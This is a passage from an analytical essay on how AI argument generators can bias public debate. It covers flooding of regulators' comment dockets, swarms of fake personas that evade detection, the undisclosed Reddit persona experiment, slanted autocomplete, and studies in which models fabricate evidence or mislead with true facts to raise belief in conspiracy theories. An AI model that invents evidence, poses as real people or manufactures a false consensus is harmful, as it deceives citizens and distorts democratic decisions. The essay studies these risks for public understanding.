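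It is also unclear how much it matters whether people know the AI's aim. Lin's participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) cites this as a reason to doubt whether the effects would appear in real politics. Costello and colleagues detected no loss of persuasion when they announced the AI's aim in advance, but they could have detected only a large one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, however, reports that such a disclosure reduces persuasion.

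Finally, each conversation had only one persuader, with no opponent to dispute false claims or raise considerations the persuader left out, as an opponent in a public debate would.

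## Tilting a debate with one-sided arguments

In a public debate, people can usually hear both an argument and the answer to it. They lose that advantage if most of what reaches them comes from one side, or if a few people make themselves look like many. A debate is biased when something other than merit tilts the arguments people encounter towards one side. An argument's merit is how well it supports its conclusion, which depends on whether its reasons are true and how relevant they are to the question.

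A debate can be biased even if every argument in it is true. Suppose the residents of a town deciding whether to accept a nuclear power station read forty accurate statements about waste, accidents and cost overruns, but none about carbon emissions or the reliability of the supply. Checking the facts in those statements would not reveal the bias. Conversely, a debate full of disinformation may favour neither side if both lie equally often.

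### Where the wrong lies

A debate can be fair without equal numbers of arguments on each side. If nine out of ten sound arguments favour vaccination, a debate can present them in that proportion without bias, and giving opponents half the time would bias it. Judging bias this way is hard, because people who disagree about a policy usually also disagree about which arguments are sound. A more practical test is whether people would meet noticeably different arguments without the suspected influence, such as extra money or extra accounts. If they would, that influence is tilting the debate.

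A courtroom lawyer argues for one side and leaves out whatever helps the other. The trial can still be fair, because the opposing lawyer can answer and everyone knows whom each lawyer represents. If the opponent cannot afford a lawyer, the trial tilts, even though the first lawyer has behaved no differently. A declared election campaign is just as open about its aim, but if it outspends its rival ten to one, voters will hear more of its arguments regardless of their merit. The debate is then biased even though nobody has deceived the voters.

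A charity that advertises on behalf of prisoners also presents only one side, and its money buys attention that its arguments would not otherwise get. By the test above, this spending tilts the debate. But if hardly anyone spoke up for prisoners before, it may correct an earlier tilt against them.

Finally, suppose one person runs 200 accounts that pose as residents of the town and post true arguments against the power station. Readers think 200 neighbours have each come to the same view.

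Arguing only one side is not wrong in itself, since barristers do it as part of their job. Large volume and unequal access can tilt a debate even when everyone can see them, but it is mostly up to whoever sets the rules to fix this, for example through spending limits or legal aid. Someone who uses 200 accounts to argue one side also deceives readers, who could make allowance for the campaign if they knew about it.

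### Showing only one side

The easiest way to tilt a debate with an argument generator is to request arguments for only one stance. Someone using Arg-CTRL to argue against nuclear energy would enter only CON codes for that topic.

This misleads people partly because they treat the number of arguments as evidence. In an example with invented figures, 60% of the arguments a resident comes across will be against the power station if it is a bad idea, and 40% if it is a good one. A resident who starts out undecided then comes across six arguments against it in a row. If these are an honest sample, with each argument found independently of the others, the odds that the power station is a bad idea become

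0.6⁶ / 0.4⁶ ≈ 11 to 1,

a probability of about 92%. But if all six come from a source that only ever posts arguments against, the resident would have seen six such arguments either way. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and only the content of the arguments should move the resident at all.

People do not discount one-sided sources this reliably. The voters in the experiments by Lin's team knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Telling readers who is behind a set of arguments lets them correct for how the arguments were selected, but they may not do so.

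A selection of arguments can also be biased when each side gets the same number. A leaflet on nuclear power with five arguments for and five against looks balanced, but its author can control which aspects the generated arguments cover. One side can be given serious points, such as accidents and radioactive waste, and the other minor ones, such as jobs at the visitor centre.

### Flooding a public consultation

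Suppose a regulator receives 50 comments for a proposal and 50 against it, and someone then submits 150 generated comments in favour. The share in favour rises to 200 out of 250, or 80%, although no resident has changed their mind. If each side starts with n comments, the number of extra comments needed to raise one side's share to s is

n(2s − 1) / (1 − s).

With n = 50, it takes 400 comments to reach 90%. The number is proportional to n, so flooding is easiest where few people normally comment.

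In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments, but this one had attracted more than 20,000 against the rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traces the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who paid for it.

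Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency's staff noticed some oddities. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. The true share of false comments could be far lower or higher than three in five, because only 3% of those contacted replied, and people whose names had been misused may have been more willing to answer.

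It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The agency never reached a definite conclusion, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote. However, the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

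Similar complaints have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named in them had not sent them. The emails had come through CiviClick. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign against air pollution rules used a platform called Speak4. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites a newspaper's finding that at least ten of the campaign's emails used people's names without their consent. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, campaigns on the other side of these disputes. The clearest wrong in all three places is the use of real people's names without permission, which would be just as wrong if humans had written the emails.

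### Counting points instead of comments

A regulator can protect itself by counting the distinct considerations the comments raise. Suppose the original 100 comments in the example raise ten considerations on each side.

| What the regulator counts | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments before the flood | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Comments after 150 generated ones arrive | 200 | 50 | 80% |
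| Aspects, if the new comments only repeat old points | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Aspects, if the new comments add two points | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Aspects, if the new comments add thirty points | 40 | 10 | 80% |

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes something similar for US regulators, which can receive hundreds of thousands of comments on a single rule. Software would group comments by the issues they raise. Form letters would still show how many people care about an issue, but a thousand copies would not count as a thousand pieces of technical evidence. At least seven federal agencies report that they already use AI to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET* (2026), which presents a large dataset of US rules and the public's comments on them.

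The last row of the table shows how a determined campaigner could get around the method. A generator with aspect control can produce thirty minor considerations as easily as thirty versions of one, and someone then has to judge whether each has merit. The software also makes mistakes, as Arg-CTRL's aspect detector did. If only aspects were counted, five thousand residents who fear a higher heating bill would count for no more than one, so the proposal includes a separate tally of how common each concern is.

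A California law that the governor signed in September 2026 forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may use AI to help with their own comments, provided that they send no more than an ordinary person might. The law therefore restricts concealment and volume, but not one-sidedness. If Clevinger's denial is accurate, the ban on pretence would not have covered the comments in Los Angeles, because it applies only when someone uses AI. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that an earlier draft put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

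### Many personas with one operator

On social media, an operator can scatter invented people across many groups and have them join ordinary conversations, whereas comments to a regulator arrive in one place, where staff can compare them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how this could develop into malicious swarms of AI agents. The agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content. They adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts posted near-identical text on a schedule, and detectors caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents that vary their wording and post at irregular times are harder to catch this way.

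Schroeder and colleagues worry most about synthetic consensus, in which a single operator makes a view seem to have wide and independent support. People judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, which is sensible if the others made up their minds separately. When 100 people estimate a quantity and their errors are unrelated, the error of their average is typically about a tenth of one person's error, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If one operator writes all 100 estimates to the same end, their average is no better than a single estimate, even though it appears to have the support of 100 people.

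Much of this is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, concludes that the components of a swarm are already emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes them from sets of AI personas that a human still directs. Human direction affects the operator's costs, but readers see a crowd of fake people either way.

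### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-documented use of AI personas in a real discussion was an experiment on ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts there without telling anyone that language models were writing the comments.

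*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. For each post, the system drafted sixteen replies, a model picked the best in a tournament, and the account posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies responded only to the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third group came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the models' instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

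The Decoder reports a success rate of 18% for the personalised replies and 17% for the generic ones, compared with about 3% for human users. The small gap between the first two fits evidence from controlled experiments that personalisation adds little. But the accounts won 137 deltas with 1,783 comments, a rate below 8%, so the reported success rates must come from a smaller set of comments. The researchers also did not assign posters at random to a human or an AI, as the persuasion experiments did. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*), so these questions may go unanswered.

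Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to help analyse 1,532 of the comments, which are public. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. The moderators' announcement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), lists accounts that claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources, and nearly two-thirds to personal experience. Earlier research on the forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, although Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare AI and human comments within the same threads.

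Each account argued against whatever the poster believed, so the accounts did not push one political side. They tilted individual discussions by giving their arguments undeserved weight. Readers reasonably trust someone who has lived through an event more than someone who speculates about it. An account that poses as a survivor gets that trust by fraud, even if its argument is good.

The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. The moderators replied that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics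 concerns* (2025) whether people will still trust that they are not talking to bots. If people lose that trust, they will doubt real survivors too.

### Imitating a known speaker

An imitation of a famous politician might be easier to spot than an invented person, because readers can compare it with how the politician talks. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, tested this with 948 people from a cross-section of British society. The researchers took questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme Question Time and had ChatGPT answer each one in the role of a person who had answered it on air.

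Participants rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. The difference in authenticity had a Cohen's d of 0.66 when people saw one answer at a time and 0.22 when they saw both (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). The comparison favoured the model, because the real speakers had to answer live and speech often reads badly as text. Still, participants rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attributed it to the wrong person, so they did not accept every answer they were shown.

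About half of the imitations differed in content from what the speaker had said, but this correlated only weakly with how authentic they seemed (−0.16). An opponent could therefore use an imitation to attribute a weak argument to a politician and make that side's case look weaker than it is. Herbold and colleagues did not test imitations that push an agenda, so how well this would work is unknown.

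### Slant in the writing tool

A debate can tilt even when every participant is sincere and posts under their own name. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant, based on GPT-3, whose suggestions for continuing their sentences deliberately favoured one answer. These participants were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a post that agreed with the assistant. In a survey afterwards, their opinions also leaned towards the assistant's answer.

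In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two experiments involving more than 2,500 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not notice the slant, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce its effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so people may partly persuade themselves when they work someone else's argument into their own text.

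Methods for detecting a flood of comments would not flag a comment written this way, because its author is a real person who believes it and sent it only once. California's law also expressly allows people to have such help.

A model may treat the two sides of a debate unevenly, as Anthropic's test found Llama 4 did, either by accident because of its training data or because its supplier chose it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and its supplier, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed at once because the change was so crude. If a supplier made its model argue one side slightly better than the other, few would notice, and the slant would affect everyone who used the model. A campaigner who floods a debate may provoke a rival to do the same, but a slant in a shared tool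 pushes writers on both sides in the same direction.

### When both sides have a generator

The effects of one-sided argument generation cancel out only if both sides have equal access to the tools, are equally willing to use them and can reach the same audience. If one side then submits 150 comments, the other can submit 150 too, and the shares return to 50%. Generators can also help people who have been at a disadvantage, since written objections have long favoured those with time, education or a lawyer. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector, a British service that drafts objections to building plans. The couple behind it estimate that they spent hundreds of hours on the planning process when they opposed a single project near their home. The committee also notes that AI can help people with disabilities to take part.

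Almost anyone can now get a competent argument from a model, but the most persuasive systems may be harder to get. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival whose case is stronger, which would bias the debate. A campaign also needs a way to reach people. Clevinger says that CiviClick contacted over half a million people from its own database to produce its 20,000 messages, and few residents' associations have such a list.

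Groups also differ in their willingness to use these methods. Several organised groups supported the rules in Los Angeles, but news reports describe a flood of emails only from opponents. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people who object to deception will not use the fake identities that make a malicious swarm effective. They can still publish generated arguments under their own names, but those arguments will not look like the views of a crowd.

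Equal reach is perhaps the least realistic assumption, because platforms decide which posts people see and often favour those that provoke outrage. Matching an opponent's output does little good if the audience never sees the replies. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulated a social network with unequal reach. One group of simulated users, representing AIs, posted more often, adapted its messages faster and had more influence over the recommendation system. It received 80% to 95% of all views. That result follows largely from the advantages the researchers gave the group, and the simulated users were simple programs, so the percentages do not carry over to real platforms. More interestingly, propaganda typically persuaded half of the simulated humans, but up to 85% when they formed their beliefs from only a few channels.

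Generated comments would do damage even if those from opposing sides cancelled out exactly. Once each side has added 150 generated comments to its original 50, the shares are equal again, but only 100 of the 400 comments come from residents. An official who reads twenty at random will see about five from residents. The total also no longer shows how much people care. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's law, told Planning Magazine that public comment relies on people having to make some effort to express an opinion. When commenting takes no effort, 20,000 comments may represent 20,000 worried households or one paying client, and an official cannot tell which from the number.

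## Disinformation: false claims and misleading truths

A campaigner who posts only true arguments can still mislead people about how many others share the campaigner's view or what the other side would say, while disinformation misleads people about the subject itself. An argument generator can produce disinformation by making false claims or by arranging true ones to suggest a false conclusion.

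### Two views of whether truth has an advantage

Inventing evidence used to take some skill, because the details had to be plausible and consistent, but a model can now do it in seconds. This raises the question of whether truth still has a persuasive advantage, meaning that an arguer can move people towards a true belief more easily than an equally capable opponent can move them towards a false one.

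The case that argument generation favors true claims assumes that true claims have more and better evidence behind them, and that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. If anyone can generate any number of arguments for almost nothing, their quality should decide the debate, and the side with better evidence should win.

One can accept the first premise and still argue that falsehood could persuade as well as truth, or even better, because people may be unable to apply their judgement in the middle of a conversation. They can't look up each claim as they hear it, so an invented statistic may work as well as a real one. An arguer who is willing to invent can also supply whatever evidence would be most convincing, whereas an honest one has to use what exists.

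The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people can tell good evidence from an imitation of it. In the contest between models and debaters, participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false, which is one sign that people can't. But those conversations were about policies, where neither position was simply false.

### Moving belief in conspiracy theories both ways

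*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared using a model to strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories with using one to weaken it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The team included the three researchers behind *Just the Facts*, who had shown in 2024 that a model can weaken such belief.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that everyone's confidence had room to rise or fall. They assigned each person at random to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory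 nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. From an average of 55, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two changes could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The standard safeguards therefore made no detectable difference.

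One participant in the second experiment started with a confidence of 49 in the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The model endorsed the claim and made up evidence for it, and the participant's confidence rose to 99.

The experiments had no control group. If belief in the theories fell on its own, as it did slightly in the control group of *Just the Facts*, the arguments against the theories would look a little more effective than they were, and the arguments for them would look a little less effective. A drop that small would not change the conclusion.

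Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of belief, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading model made many people somewhat more suspicious, while the accurate side persuaded a smaller number to more or less give up the theory.

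Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments higher, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the model on the other side. They found it more informative, less adversarial and no more biased. It had the easier social task, because it was agreeing with something they already partly believed. Still, their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading model, so people may not come to dislike such a model and avoid it.

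Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, frequent users of AI moved less, and party and ideology made no detectable difference.

### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are unusual beliefs, and many people enjoy them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with quiz questions instead. In their first experiment, which had 1,242 participants, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the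 quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading people. Accuracy rose 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for right answers and fell 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. But people who worked alone got 70.2% right, so they had far more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Claude corrected 41% (12.2 / 29.8) of the mistakes people would otherwise have made and spoiled 22% (15.1 / 70.2) of the correct answers. By this measure, arguments for right answers were more persuasive, probably because many people already knew something about the question.

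That advantage may depend on who is arguing. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better with true claims than with false ones, but models did not. The researchers suggest that this could be because the models were more persuasive overall, in which case the advantage of truth would shrink further as models improve. The advantage also appeared only when people had a conversation. When people saw only a hint, without reasons, false hints moved them as easily as true ones. This fits the first premise of the argument for truth, since better evidence can't help unless someone presents it.

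Liu and colleagues also found that people grew warier of a misleading model. Over the ten questions, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not clearly change. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed its advice 73% of the time before such an episode and 61% afterwards. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern. However, people who stayed this confident while a human persuader argued for the wrong answer followed the human's advice about as often afterwards as before.

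A persuader's track record therefore offers some protection, as long as people know enough to notice an error and can tell that the next argument comes from the same source. An operator who posts under a new name each time makes it harder for them to tell.

Claude also wrote about five times as much per chat as the human persuaders and used more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". People more often followed persuaders who used such words, and Claude's greater use of them statistically accounted for part of its lead. Liu and colleagues did not vary the wording experimentally, so these words may only be correlated with whatever persuaded people.

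### Persuasion techniques in true and false claims

Persuasion techniques could make false claims more convincing even without invented evidence. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) tested seven common techniques on 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Each participant read eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false, and rated their agreement with each statement's main claim from 1 to 6. Five statements used a persuasion technique and three were plain. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so the experiment does not measure how well AI uses these techniques.

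The table shows how much each technique changed agreement, compared with the plain statements.

| Technique | Example of the wording | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "Renowned climate scientists are confident" | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | "There is no middle ground" | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Bandwagon | "The overwhelming majority of people and scientists agrees" | −0.07 | +0.01 |
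| Casting doubt | "Doubt people who claim" | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Loaded language | "It is foolish to" | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Name-calling | "They are paid lobbyists" | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | "It's that simple" | −0.25 | −0.19 |

On average, the techniques reduced agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and had no clear effect on agreement with false ones. Only the appeal to authority and the black-and-white fallacy increased agreement with false claims, and these effects were small compared with the 1.26-point gap in agreement between plain true claims and plain false ones. That gap comes largely from what Europeans already believe about the climate, so it does not show that they could spot a falsehood on an unfamiliar subject.

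The statements with techniques were also longer, averaging 65 words rather than 42, and participants found them harder to understand, so skilled writers might get better results from the same techniques. But Bruns and colleagues still found a negative overall effect after adjusting for how easy participants found the statements to understand.

An appeal to authority in support of climate misinformation is usually a false claim itself, because the experts do not hold the view attributed to them. A fact-checker can catch it by asking what climate scientists think. ArgU already has a control code for appeals to a source's authority, so a user can request this technique directly.

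The results favour plain writing for people with a true case. *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, a summary from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran the experiment, advises public institutions to be cautious about using such techniques. The two that did worst were insulting opponents and shutting down discussion. The calm, fact-heavy style of the persuasive models avoids both, whichever side they are used to support.

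### Telling a model to argue truthfully

Pushing a model to be more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instead gave the standard GPT-4o a truth constraint, an instruction to argue only with accurate claims. They no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to be both accurate and persuasive. It then argued for or against conspiracy theories with 818 new participants.

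An automated fact-checker scored the model's claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted scores below 40 as false.

| GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
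| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Instructing the model to argue honestly cut the rise in belief by about 60% and left the fall about the same. The model was then more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it, an advantage it did not have when it could lie.

Part of the change came from the model switching sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not try. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. If x is the average rise in the other 85%, then

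0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55,

which gives x ≈ 7.8. The rise therefore shrank from about 12 points to about 8 because the honest arguments were weaker, and from about 8 to 4.6 because the model sometimes argued for the truth instead. Costello and colleagues credit the improvement mostly to the model's failure to follow instructions, but by this estimate weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

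This comparison is less reliable than the ones within each experiment. The researchers recruited the third group separately and did not register their plans for this experiment in advance, and the group's members were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. However, age did not predict how much people's views changed, and the drop is so large that differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain it. The larger limitation is that whoever writes a model's instructions can also delete them, so an instruction to be truthful helps when a company controls the product but not when a propagandist runs the model.

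### Misleading people with true statements

Even the truth-constrained model raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two facts side by side so they seemed connected.

For example, someone could argue for the chemtrails theory using only true statements. The US Army secretly sprayed a chemical over St Louis in the 1950s, aircraft today release silver iodide into clouds to produce rain, and rainwater contains aluminium. A reader who sees only these facts may not know that the Army was studying how a biological weapon would spread, that cloud seeding is a publicly known practice, or that aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust and reaches rain through dust.

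The mistake lies in how much weight the facts get. A fact supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader who starts at even odds assumes that each of these facts is three times as likely if the government is spraying people. The odds then become

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1,

or a probability of about 96%. If the facts would have been there anyway, each multiplies the odds by 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. Confirming the three facts does not correct this error, because the reader was right about the facts and wrong about what they show.

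The conversations offer some evidence that this happens. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of each experiment's conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate on average. Where the model argued for the theory in these conversations, belief in it still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

This does not isolate paltering, however. The truth-constrained conversations contained about 12 checkable claims each, of which 5.9% were false, or about seven false claims for every ten conversations. One false claim at the right moment could account for much of the persuasive effect. To measure paltering properly, researchers would have to remove every false claim before participants saw it.

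Fact-checkers who checked each claim separately would have flagged fewer than a quarter of the claims that the standard GPT-4o made for conspiracy theories, and about one in seventeen of those it made under the truth constraint. Labelling the remaining claims as true might even make the whole argument look sounder. For a check to be useful, they have to judge whether the conclusion follows from the claims and what someone who knows the subject would add. That takes more knowledge than looking up a number, and the answer is easier to dispute.

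*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways models deceive, and it counts accurate quotations used out of context as deception, alongside fabrication and omission. An argument generator makes this kind of deception easy, because its codes for stance and aspect determine what it mentions.

### Four models with the same instructions

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most capable at the time. All four had their normal safeguards, and their instructions allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the conspiracy theory.

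| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The people the researchers had meant it to mislead ended up believing the theory less. This result was stronger than the truth constraint's, and because it came from the model's training, an operator could not have removed it by deleting a sentence from the instructions.

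The other three models moved belief further than GPT-4o had in either direction. When they argued against the theory, belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. Gemini was better at correcting than at misleading, but Claude was somewhat better at misleading, so the three together show no general advantage for truth.

Claude's share of false claims was half that of Grok or Gemini, yet it raised belief at least as much. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the finding that telling a model to use made-up information does not make it more persuasive. It also means that the share of false claims is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do.

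Chatbots' safeguards against conspiracy theories were already uneven in November 2024, when FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, posed as a casually curious user and asked leading chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. Protection varied with the chatbot and the theory. It seemed strongest where an answer might look racist or touch on a national trauma such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Developers have since replaced all of those chatbots, and the four models in the table also have successors, so neither comparison shows which company's current model is safest. However, GPT-5.2 shows that a highly capable model can refuse to argue for a conspiracy theory and still argue effectively against one.

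### Correction, and what people will say in public

If the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told the participant after the conversation that it might have used false information. A second model then read the whole exchange, including the first model's instructions, and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. In the second, it dropped by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below that level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10.

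False beliefs that people get from a model are therefore not especially hard to undo, at least within minutes. But the conditions for correction here were close to ideal. The correction came at once and addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and the people responsible for the deception admitted to it. Someone misled by an anonymous account usually gets none of this, and may never find out that a correction exists.

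In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. Here truth had a clear advantage. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

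Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share of people who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but both increases narrowly missed statistical significance. The share did not clearly change with Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguments against the theories had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguments for them.

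The gap remained even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side, so belief alone can't explain it. People may be more careful about what they publicly endorse than about what they privately suspect, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This caution would slow disinformation that spreads from person to person.

The posts were imaginary, though, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. The participants were also unsure. Committed believers, who may do much of the real posting, might feel no such reluctance. An operator with a generator and false accounts can also publish the posts without persuading anyone to share them.

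## Use in influence operations and its measured effect

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what the public thinks or does while hiding who is behind it. To succeed, it must publish posts, reach people with them, and change some of those people's minds. Accounts of these operations often don't separate the three steps, and so treat a count of fake articles as a measure of influence.

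Take an operator who publishes 100 articles, each of which finds 20 readers, and assume that one reader in 100 changes their mind (the figures are invented). The operation persuades

100 × 20 × 0.01 = 20 people.

If a generator produces 1,000 articles for the same money and each new article attracts 20 new readers, the total rises to 200. The total stays at 20 if the original 2,000 readers are split among the 1,000 articles, two per article.

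Generators mainly cut the cost of producing text, which is the first step in an influence operation. Experiments with paid participants show that this text can be persuasive, but an operator still has to find followers, a broadcaster or a willing editor to spread it.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what operators ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's model Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, so they do not represent typical misuse.

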